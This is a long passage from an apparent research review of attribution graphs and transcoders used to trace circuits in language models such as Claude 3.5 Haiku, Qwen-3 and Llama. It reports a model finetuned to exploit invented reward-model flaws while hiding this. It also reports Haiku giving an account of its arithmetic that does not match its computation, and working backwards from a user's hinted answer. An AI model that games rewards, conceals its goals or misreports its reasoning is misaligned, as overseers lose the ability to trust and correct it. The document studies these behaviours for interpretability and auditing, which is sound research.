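| Add | one of the two numbers | a number ending in 6, or a number around 30 |
| Lookup table | a combination of both numbers | one ending in 6 and the other in 9 |
| Sum | a property of the answer | a sum ending in 5, or a sum around 92 |

The virtual weights mostly connect add features to lookup-table features, lookup-table features to sum features, and rough sum features to more exact ones. Most of these connections make sense given the plots of the two features. For example, features that promote a number ending in 5 get input from the lookup-table features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8. The interventions on 36+59 tested one case of this arrangement, and based on the weights, it seems to apply to other pairs of numbers as well.

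Addition requires an intermediate step because no single threshold can pick out exactly the pairs of numbers whose sum ends in 5. The lookup-table features provide that step, and two steps are enough. Suppose a lookup-table feature receives 1.0 if the first number ends in 6 and another 1.0 if the second ends in 9, with a bias of -1.5. It activates at 0.5 when both are true and stays inactive otherwise. A feature for sums ending in 5 can then add up ten such features, one for each ordered pair of last digits whose sum ends in 5.

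Almost none of the features represent the full answer until the last few layers. Before that, the model combines partial results, such as the last digit and the rough size. This agrees with earlier research on neurons, which described addition in language models as a "bag of heuristics". The virtual weights also show how the heuristics feed into each other.

Few other behaviours are this easy to study. The researchers could test every input, so they didn't have to guess what a feature does from a sample of text. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets all 10,000 problems right and the 18-layer model gets 98.6%, so there are hardly any failures to explain. The numbers are always in the same place in the prompt, and the features combine them at a single token, the equals sign. Combining them at one token suits virtual weights, which cover only direct connections on the same token, not attention.

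A circuit for refusing harmful requests has none of these advantages. Even for addition, the study covers only one way of writing the problem, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the same features for "What is thirty-six plus fifty-nine?"

### When one mechanism looks like several

Most behaviours have too many possible inputs to list, so a researcher has to trace a sample of prompts and look for what the graphs have in common. The simplest approach is to find the features that appear in every graph, but this can fail even if the model does the same thing each time.

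This happened with the twelve "during" prompts, where Haiku gave the same answer every time but no single feature was active on all of them. Ameisen and colleagues see this as feature splitting, in which a transcoder learns several narrow features instead of the one general feature a person would expect. For example, one feature might promote "during" before the name of a war, and another before a stage of a medical procedure. The features became less general as the transcoder got bigger. A smaller transcoder would have broader features but would miss more of the model's computation.

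Suppose six features promote "during" and each prompt activates two of them at random. The chance that two prompts have no such feature in common is:

$$\binom{4}{2} \Big/ \binom{6}{2} = \frac{6}{15} = 40\%$$

A researcher who compared the two graphs feature by feature could easily conclude that the model has two separate mechanisms.

Averaging the graphs can similarly hide important features. If one feature contributes 3.0 to the output on half of the prompts and a second feature does the same on the other half, each averages 1.5. Pruning might then remove both, even though one or the other contributes 3.0 on every prompt. If a feature contributes 2.0 on half of the prompts and -2.0 on the other half, its average is zero and it disappears from the graph. The spread across prompts is therefore as important as the average.

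A related fault is feature absorption, where a general feature fails to activate on specific cases that have features of their own. For example, a transcoder's feature for US cities might not activate on New York or Los Angeles because each has its own feature. The graph for a prompt about New York would then lack the general feature, even if the model treats New York like any other city.

A transcoder can have several features for the same thing without splitting them by context. In the translation prompt that Shabalin and Piotrowski studied, a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B had multiple features in one pruned graph that respond most strongly to "red". The two they examined most closely were active at the same time, and the decoder vector of each was close to a combination of just four neurons. Because features like these appear together, a researcher can group them on the first prompt. Features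 that split by context are harder to group, since only one of them may appear on any given prompt.

The usual solution is to group features by role before comparing prompts. All the features that promote "during" would form one supernode, whichever of them are active. In the averaging example, this supernode would contribute 3.0 on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues warn that grouping by hand probably loses information. They think a transcoder with features at several levels of generality would be a better solution, and point to "Matryoshka" SAEs as a step in this direction.

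Grouping features by role can also hide real differences between them, so the researcher needs to test the grouping. On one prompt, she can suppress the active "during" features and activate those from another prompt at their usual strength. If the model still writes "during", the two sets have the same effect on the output. They could still activate for different reasons, so she also has to compare what activates each set before claiming the whole circuit is the same.

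### Choosing and testing a family of prompts

A family of prompts should vary the things that are claimed not to matter. For the acronym circuit, these are the organisation, the letters and the length of the name. The family should also include a few prompts just outside the class, such as a name followed by a date in parentheses. If the circuit is equally active on these prompts, it is probably not specific to acronyms.

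Ameisen and colleagues suggest ignoring features that are present on every prompt in a family. On addition problems, this would remove the features that respond to maths problems in general and leave those that depend on the numbers. This makes graphs smaller, but it only suits questions about what differs between the prompts, because it removes the features a researcher would need to study what they share.

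After finding a circuit on some of the prompts, she should test it on others that she hasn't traced. For each one, she can predict which groups of features will be active and what will happen to the output if she suppresses them. Suppose the prediction holds on all $n$ new prompts. The highest failure rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

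Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and thirty out of thirty with a rate of up to about 10%, if the new prompts are a random sample from the class. Thirty sentences from one template are much weaker evidence because they mostly test the same wording.

Paraphrases and translations are a harder test. Ameisen and colleagues developed their methods using prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and a French version, "Fait: Michael Jordan joue au". The features that recognise particular words will differ between the two. If the features in the middle layers also differ, the researcher must either narrow her claim to English or show that the two sets have the same function.

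The family should also include prompts that the model answers incorrectly. If the proposed circuit is just as active on those prompts, it can't fully explain when the model succeeds.

### Looking for patterns in thousands of graphs

Annotating graphs by hand now takes much longer than calculating them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that, with a limit of 7,500 feature nodes, calculating a graph takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model it used (0.6 billion parameters) and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. At 90 seconds each, a thousand graphs would take about 25 hours to calculate, while annotating them by hand at an hour or two each would take most of a working year.

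Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, avoided reading the graphs at all. They asked whether a graph's overall shape reveals that a model has made a mistake while writing out its reasoning step by step. They trained per-layer transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model from Meta, and calculated one graph for each reasoning step. They then reduced each graph to a list of statistics, including:

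- the number of active features, and how they are distributed over the layers
- the average and maximum activation and influence of the features
- the density of connections and the length of paths from the prompt to the output
- the probability of the model's most likely next token

The researchers trained a standard classifier to predict from these statistics whether a step was wrong. The steps came from Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. For the first two, a larger language model and a program both checked each step, and the researchers kept only the labels on which the two agreed. For GSM8K, only the language model labelled the steps. The researchers also discarded everything after the first error in each solution, because it is unclear whether a correct calculation based on a wrong number should count as correct.

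They compared the classifier with ten other methods. Five used the model's output probabilities, and five used its internal activations. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 50% is chance:

| Classifier trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
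| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |
| Best of the ten other methods | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |

When trained and tested on the same task, the graph classifier clearly beat every alternative. The Boolean result is the least certain because only 0.2% of those steps were wrong, so the test set contains only about 50 errors. The baselines may also have been weak. Two of them were probes, small classifiers trained on the model's activations, and they scored only 53 to 56%. The probes averaged activations over a whole step, so a better design might narrow the gap.

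A high AUROC doesn't make the classifier practical when errors are rare. On arithmetic, where 1.2% of steps were wrong, catching 95% of the errors meant flagging 37% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps, the classifier would catch 114 of 120 errors and raise about 3,660 false alarms. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a research tool, partly because it needs far more computation than the alternatives.

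The classifiers did poorly on tasks they hadn't trained on. They scored below 60% in four of the six cases, and slightly worse than chance in two of those four. The researchers conclude that errors in different kinds of reasoning leave different patterns in the graph. That may be right, but the tasks also differ in ways unrelated to errors. If graphs for word problems normally have more active features than graphs for Boolean expressions, a threshold learned on one will be wrong for the other. Rescaling the statistics within each task before the transfer would help separate these explanations. A classifier trained on all three tasks did well on arithmetic and GSM8K, so one classifier can learn several patterns, but this doesn't show that the patterns have anything in common.

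It is also unclear how much the graph's structure matters. Removing the statistics on density and paths lowered the arithmetic score only from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing those on activation and influence lowered it to 88.3%. Most of the signal may therefore come from which features are strongly active or influential rather than from how they connect.

Zhao and colleagues traced the last token of each step, after the model had already written it, so the graph explains what the model was about to write next. Tracing from the end of the previous step lowered the arithmetic score to 86.0% and the Boolean score to 68.7%, but made no real difference on GSM8K. Some of the signal could therefore come from how the model responds to a mistake already in its text, rather than from the computation that caused the mistake.

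The researchers also used the classifier to pick individual errors to correct. Given (7\*((5+9)+7)), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 and then wrongly multiplied 7 by 14. The graph showed a very active last-layer feature associated with multiplication. When they set it to zero, the model added 7 first and got the right answer, 147. In a second case, strengthening a multiplication feature corrected a mistake with a minus sign.

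These interventions show that the features can affect the outcome, but there were only two interventions and neither had a control. A last-layer feature is also very close to the output, so suppressing it may do little more than make the model less likely to write "multiply". That doesn't explain why the model chose the wrong operation. To support a claim about order-of-operations errors in general, the researchers would need to suppress the same feature on many such errors, and on steps where the model correctly multiplies. If suppression fixes the errors only by discouraging multiplication everywhere, it will also damage the correct steps.

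## How well the method carries over to other behaviours, models and kinds of network

Given a set of transcoders, a researcher can run the tracing procedure on almost any transformer and get a graph, but the graph may not lead to an explanation that survives interventions. There is plenty of evidence that the procedure runs on other models, and some good evidence for its explanations of selected behaviours. There is much less evidence on whether different models use the same circuit for the same task.

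### Ten behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion to the methods paper by Ameisen and colleagues, covers the broadest set of behaviours. It uses the CLT with 30 million features in ten case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. The subjects include arithmetic, medical questions, refusals and poetry.

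They estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough impression, since they say the rate is hard to quantify and they judged for themselves what counted as satisfying. They also built the method and knew its interface well, so a newcomer could easily do worse.

All ten case studies are successes, and the team calls them "undoubtedly a biased sample". But they tried to choose each case before running interventions on it, and they fixed the feature labels and groups before seeing the results, so they were less able to keep only the cases whose interventions worked. The one-quarter figure is therefore roughly how often a graph looks informative, and the interventions are a mostly separate test of what the graph seems to show.

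A researcher with one behaviour to explain can try several prompts. If each had an independent 25% chance of success, the chance that at least one of four would succeed is $1 - 0.75^4$, or about 68%. The real figure is probably lower, because the usual obstacles, such as missing attention circuits and large errors, tend to affect every prompt for the same behaviour. When a graph does work, the team reports that a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up tests.

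### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming is the clearest case in which the researchers found something they didn't expect. They gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model that writes one token at a time could improvise this, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and then picking a last word that both rhymes and makes sense. The team expected as much, and according to Anthropic, they had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead.

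Tracing back from "rabbit", the final word of the second line, showed that an important part of the path ran through the line break before that line. Rhyme features on "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, and these later promoted "rabbit" as the final word. If Haiku had improvised, the trace should have led instead to features for rhyme and meaning that combine at the end of the second line. The "rabbit" and "habit" features seem to be ordinary features for those words, not special features for planning.

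Lindsey and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- **Suppressing the planned word.** When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote "a powerful habit" after "His hunger was". The change affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.
- **Replacing it.** They suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and activated a "green" feature from another poem. "Green" became the most likely ending.
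- **Moving the intervention.** They repeated the replacement at other tokens, one at a time. It worked only at the line break.
- **Trying other poems.** They activated "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases.

The third test is especially useful because the steering was very strong, with factors of 10 to 15. If strength alone were enough to produce "green", steering at other tokens should have produced it too.

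The test on 25 poems shows that features at the line break can determine the next line's ending, even when that word doesn't rhyme, such as "green" after a line ending in "light". This is weaker evidence than it seems, because it doesn't show that the model normally chooses its ending there. The suppression tests are better evidence of that, but they focus on one couplet. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the CLT may lack the right features, or the model may improvise.

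Calling this a "plan" also doesn't imply that the model had settled on one word. When the researchers sampled the second line 500 times without intervening, more lines ended in "habit" or in "it" than in "rabbit". This fits the graph, where features for more than one candidate word were active at once.

The main lesson for someone studying an unknown circuit is that tracing backwards can lead to a place they had no particular reason to examine. It led researchers at Anthropic to a line break, whereas someone who set out to test improvisation might have examined only the last few words of the line.

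### Circuits that recur within one model

Several of the Haiku studies suggest that a circuit found on one kind of prompt can help to explain another. The best example is addition. The lookup-table feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 also activates in text that contains no visible sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the publication year is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the model predicts it using some of the same features as in "36+59". When the team replaced the lookup-table feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

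The same features appeared when the team asked Haiku "What is 36+59?" in a chat. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1, which doesn't match the parallel paths in the graph. The team still can't explain how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

In a test across languages, the researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They identified 27 features in the groups that seemed to work in all three languages. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Pruning can therefore make a circuit look much less shared than it is. Comparing only the pruned graphs would give an overlap of 37%, although 74% of the features were active on every prompt.

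An intervention supported the idea that English, French and Chinese prompts share at least part of the circuit. The team replaced the features for opposites in each language with features for synonyms from an English prompt, and Haiku then gave a suitable synonym in that language. In every language, this worked only once the replacement features were about four times as active as usual, so they may capture only part of the mechanism. An important link, from "opposite" to "large", also seems to run through attention patterns.

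The circuit for familiar names carried over to a different kind of question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features from the Michael Jordan prompt were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Haiku probably recognised the name and, because of that, answered as if it had the relevant information.

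### Cases where the answer was partly known

Other case studies are weaker evidence about unknown circuits because the researchers had a good idea of what they would find. In one, the user asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5 and suggested that the answer was 4. Haiku claimed that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed Haiku dividing the suggested answer by 5, and suppressing the features for "4", "5" or division moved the response away from 0.8. When the team changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to match.

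That last test needs no transcoder and is strong evidence on its own that the model was working backwards. The graph also shows the intermediate division step, but not why the model used the hint, which again probably depends on attention. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they had a clear guess beforehand, so the example doesn't simulate an audit in which nobody knows what to look for.

The researchers also studied a version of Haiku that another team had given a secret goal. That team finetuned it on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The team then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws and to avoid mentioning them. One supposed flaw was a preference for poems followed by an extra verse about the poem. The model learned to write such verses, although nobody had trained it to exploit that flaw.

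Lindsey and colleagues trained a new CLT with 10 million features on this model. One feature, which represents the invented flaws, activated on all 100 of their short chat prompts. It activated on only one of the same 100 texts without the chat formatting. They then suppressed this feature and several related ones:

| Behaviour | Before | After suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem | about 48% | about 12% |
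| Telling the user to call the emergency services | 42% | 6% |
| Telling the user to vote | 56% | 0% |

(The last two rows are for the same question, about law schools, with 50 samples each.)

These are large effects on unwanted behaviour in the original model. The CLT also carried over well to chat data, which it was not trained on. But the researchers already knew what the goal was, and the documents describing it gave the feature an unusually clear set of examples. Someone without that knowledge would have had to pick the feature out from 10 million. The team warns that if its method found no problem in a model, this would be only modest evidence that the model was safe.

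Results also varied between medical prompts. For a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, the graph showed features for her symptoms activating features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication that the prompt didn't name. When the team suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku asked about a symptom that fits gallbladder disease instead of one that fits preeclampsia. For a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, Haiku suggested asking about chest pain. Features for a heart attack or similar emergency contributed to this suggestion, but they got little input from his symptoms, and the team couldn't tell whether the model was comparing diagnoses.

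### Planning in models of different sizes

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* asks whether open models plan in the way Haiku seems to, and gives a stricter definition. Suppose a model has read $n$ tokens. It is planning if it has an internal representation of some token or concept $t$ that meets two conditions:

1. **Forward planning.** The representation causes the model to write $t$ at position $n + k$, with $k > 1$, so $t$ comes later than the next token.
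2. **Backward planning.** The representation also causes the model to write words before $t$ that prepare for it.

Being able to predict a model's later output from its activations isn't enough to show that the model is planning, though earlier studies often treated it as enough. A model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 is easy to predict many tokens ahead, but it doesn't need a plan. The second condition also rules out cases like "The capital of Texas is Austin", where a model might already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas" but would write "is" in any case.

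The researchers used per-layer transcoders to trace circuits in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their main task, the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before a word it hasn't yet written, such as "accountant". All the models were right over 80% of the time when the answer was "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did as well when the answer was "an", and the two smallest always chose "a".

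To find planning features automatically, researchers looked for features active on the last word of the prompt that either promote the planned word or have it in at least five of their ten strongest examples. Setting these features to zero made the models that had succeeded worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five greatly improved the models that had failed. Multiplying random features didn't help.

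Most of the "accountant" feature's influence seems to go through later features that promote "a" or "an". The feature could also promote "an" directly if it pointed in roughly the same direction, so the researchers repeated the test with all other features frozen, which leaves only direct effects. The effects were much smaller.

These findings apply to cases where the right answer was "an". When it was "a", neither intervention made much difference. The models may default to "a", and the planned word may be needed only to override that default. This explanation is plausible, but it means that about half of the task provides little evidence of planning.

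The tests help explain why the middle-sized models are less reliable. When the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters wrongly produced "a", they had far fewer planning features active than when they correctly produced "an". The 14-billion-parameter model had many active in both cases. The two smaller models therefore seem to have a rudimentary form of the mechanism but don't use it consistently.

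### The same task with a different circuit

On rhyming couplets, the Qwen models came closer to the improvisation that the Haiku team had expected. The researchers collected 985 opening lines and traced up to 100 successful rhymes per model. In the larger models, they found little preparation at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, features for the approaching end became active and made attention heads attend to the end of the first line. The heads then brought forward features for the first line's ending sound, which promoted a rhyming word.

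To test for planning, the researchers multiplied the rhyme features at the end of the first line by -3 and activated those from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The larger models then produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time, which is good evidence of planning because their normal success rate is only about 60%.

To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from two versions of the second line, one written normally and one written under steering. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme and had it finish each version. If the earlier words in the steered line had helped set up the new rhyme, the model should have found the rhyme more often when finishing that line. It did about equally well on both, so the earlier words seem to have done little to set up the rhyme.

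The Qwen models and Haiku can both rhyme, but they probably use different circuits. The comparison is imperfect because the Haiku study steered features for particular words, while the Qwen study steered features for sounds. It is much easier for a writer to prepare for "rabbit", by mentioning hunger, than for every word that rhymes with "stayed". The two studies also used different types of transcoder.

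A further test on Qwen did use features for particular words. The researchers found features that promote a specific rhyme before it is due, though only in the circuits for a small minority of couplets. They activated these features in the middle of ordinary children's stories. The larger models more often produced the word and built a suitable phrase around it, such as "in the night". However, few outputs contained the word, made sense and also adapted the wording to suit it.

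The paper concludes that these models learn to plan separately for each task, rather than learning one general planning circuit. A model might plan for "an" but not for a rhyme because planning for "an" is more useful for predicting ordinary text. So even a mechanism that has been well tested on one task and model is only a hypothesis about how a model does another task, or how another model works.

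Such a study doesn't require a large laboratory. The experiments fit on a graphics card with 40 gigabytes of memory and take about a day on a single Nvidia H200. The researchers recommend 3 terabytes of disk space.

### Tracing what finetuning changed

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* changes what the transcoder has to imitate. The paper compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the base model, with a version finetuned to write out long chains of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Instead of approximating a whole MLP, each adapter learns only the difference between the two models' MLPs:

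$$\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x) \approx \text{MLP}_{\text{finetuned}}(x)$$

This is a much easier target. The adapters have 8,192 features in each of 28 layers, but on average only 0.1 to 10 are active per layer on each token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders. Every feature also describes something that finetuning changed, so the researcher doesn't have to search through features for what the base model could already do.

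To test whether the adapters work layer by layer, the training runs the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other, and penalises any difference in the final prediction. Without this penalty, the internal activations still matched well, but mixing layers from the two models caused much larger errors.

The finetuned model's most likely next token differs from the one predicted by each of these models at the following rates:

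| Model compared with the finetuned one | Different next token |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Finetuned model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, with the sparsest adapters | 13.6% |
| The same, with the densest adapters | 9.2% |
| The same, with the MLPs themselves retrained | 8.5% |

The adapters come close to the results in the last row, which are roughly the best anyone could expect with the same training data. They also reproduced the finetuned model's long answers and typically recovered 50 to 90% of its accuracy gains on reasoning benchmarks. The model in the second row had all the finetuned model's attention layers but showed little sign of the new style of reasoning. The changes to the MLPs are therefore essential to the behaviour, though they may not be enough without the changes to attention.

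The researchers then looked for the source of words such as "Wait", which reasoning models often write before checking or revising a step. Using attribution graphs, they traced these words to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these features from the adapters shortened the answers by over half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the finetuned model itself also shortened its answers, with a slight loss of accuracy.

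The test on the finetuned model makes the result much more convincing. But 5,600 features are far too many for a person to read as a circuit, so the result is closer to locating the behaviour than to explaining each step.

The paper also gives a rough breakdown of what else finetuning changed, for which a language model sorted a sample of 7,000 features by the text that activates them. It classed about 48% as general language, 37% as specific to subjects such as maths and code, and only 8.6% as directly related to reasoning. This suggests that much of the finetuning went into knowledge of particular subjects, but the evidence is weak because a few reasoning features could affect the answers more than thousands of others.

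Adapters are probably the most promising way to look for changes that nobody has noticed, since each feature is a candidate change. They have been tried here on only one pair of models, and they can't represent changes to attention. A feature's examples show where the finetuned model computes something new, but the base model may already have had the concept.

### Replications on small open models

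The cross-organisation review by Lindsey and colleagues describes attempts to repeat Anthropic's work using open models. Several groups wrote their own software, and users had made over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by the time of the review. The graphs generally made sense, though there were some missing pieces and some features that nobody could interpret. Because the models were small, their behaviours and mechanisms were often less interesting than those in Haiku.

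Gemma-2-2B and Haiku match most closely on the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Both activate features for Texas and then features that promote "Austin", and both also have a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". In both models, swapping the Texas features for another state's changes the answer. In Haiku, swapping in features for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople", although places outside the United States needed stronger steering.

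The shared outline is encouraging because the two models are so different. However, their transcoders have different features, so the match is between groups of features that people labelled by hand. The researchers working on Gemma also already knew Anthropic's result. Two models could also share these steps but look up each fact differently.

Some replications found mechanisms that weren't in the Haiku studies. Hanna and Mueller studied how Llama-3.2-1B handles ambiguous openings such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where "the file" could be what the suspect changed or the start of a new clause, as in "the file was discarded". They found features that track where clauses end and which word is the subject. Intervening on these features changed how the model continued the sentence.

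Other results are harder to interpret. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es" with dedicated features for "-ent". The models may combine several rough clues, or the transcoder may have split one feature into pieces. The greater-than replication in GPT2-small raised the same doubt.

The review also shows that transcoders with more accurate reconstructions can produce worse graphs. Skip transcoders reconstructed the MLPs of GPT2-small more accurately than ordinary per-layer ones, but their graphs had lower replacement scores in most settings. The researchers suspect that their linear path carries errors forward from earlier layers. Skip transcoders had an overall advantage over per-layer ones in Llama 3.2 1B, but CLTs did better than either type in both models.

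Further training had a similar result. When the researchers trained GPT2-small's skip transcoders further to match the model's final predictions, the KL divergence from those predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the average replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. A researcher moving to a new model should therefore compare graphs from a few candidate transcoders rather than rely on the settings that worked best elsewhere.

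### Networks that don't produce text

A transcoder needs only the vectors that enter and leave an MLP, so the network doesn't have to work with language. *DifFRACT*, for example, used transcoders on an image generator. But accurate reconstruction and readable features are only the start of a circuit analysis, and several later steps depend on text.

De-embeddings need a vocabulary of tokens, and researchers usually label features using passages that people can read. In an image model, they would have to use parts of pictures instead. In a model of gene activity in single cells, they would need genes or cell types that biologists already understand, so a feature for an unknown biological process might look like noise.

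The trace also needs a starting point, which in a language model is usually the logit of one token. Haiku begins most refusals with "I", so the team could trace a refusal from that word. A picture has no such token, but according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a researcher can trace from any direction in the model's activations, such as one that separates two kinds of output. She would first have to show that the direction affects the output, since a direction that only correlates with it would give a misleading graph.

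Interventions work on image generators as they do on language models. If certain features seem to make a generator draw stripes, suppressing them should remove the stripes and leave the rest of the picture much the same.

### How far each claim reaches

| Study | Model | Unknown beforehand | Main test | Reach of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues, rhyming | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The mechanism, which the team expected to be improvisation | Suppressing and replacing planned words | Planned words found in about half of the poems |
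| Lindsey and colleagues, misleading hint | Claude 3.5 Haiku | The details, though the team had a clear guess | Suppressing features and changing the hint | One type of maths problem |
| Lindsey and colleagues, secret goal | A finetuned Claude 3.5 Haiku | How the known goal affected answers | Suppressing features for the invented flaws | A few behaviours in one specially trained model |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Whether the models plan, and at what size | Removing and amplifying features, with random controls | Simple grammar tasks, with little backward planning in couplets |
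| *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* | A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model | Which changes to the MLPs produce "Wait" | Removing features from the adapters and suppressing them in the model | One pair of models, without changes to attention |
| Hanna and Mueller, in the review by Lindsey and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | How the model reads ambiguous sentences | Changing features and checking the continuation | Certain ambiguous sentence openings |
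| Dallas replication, in the review by Lindsey and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Little, since the Haiku circuit was public | Replacing one state's features with another's | Similar groups of features in two models |
| Goodfire, greater-than | GPT2-small | Little, since researchers had already mapped the circuit | Effects on the output, without ablation | One traced prompt, with checks on about 100 start years |
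| Zhao and colleagues, reasoning errors | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Whether graphs differ when a step is wrong | A classifier, plus two interventions | Good within each task, poor on new ones |
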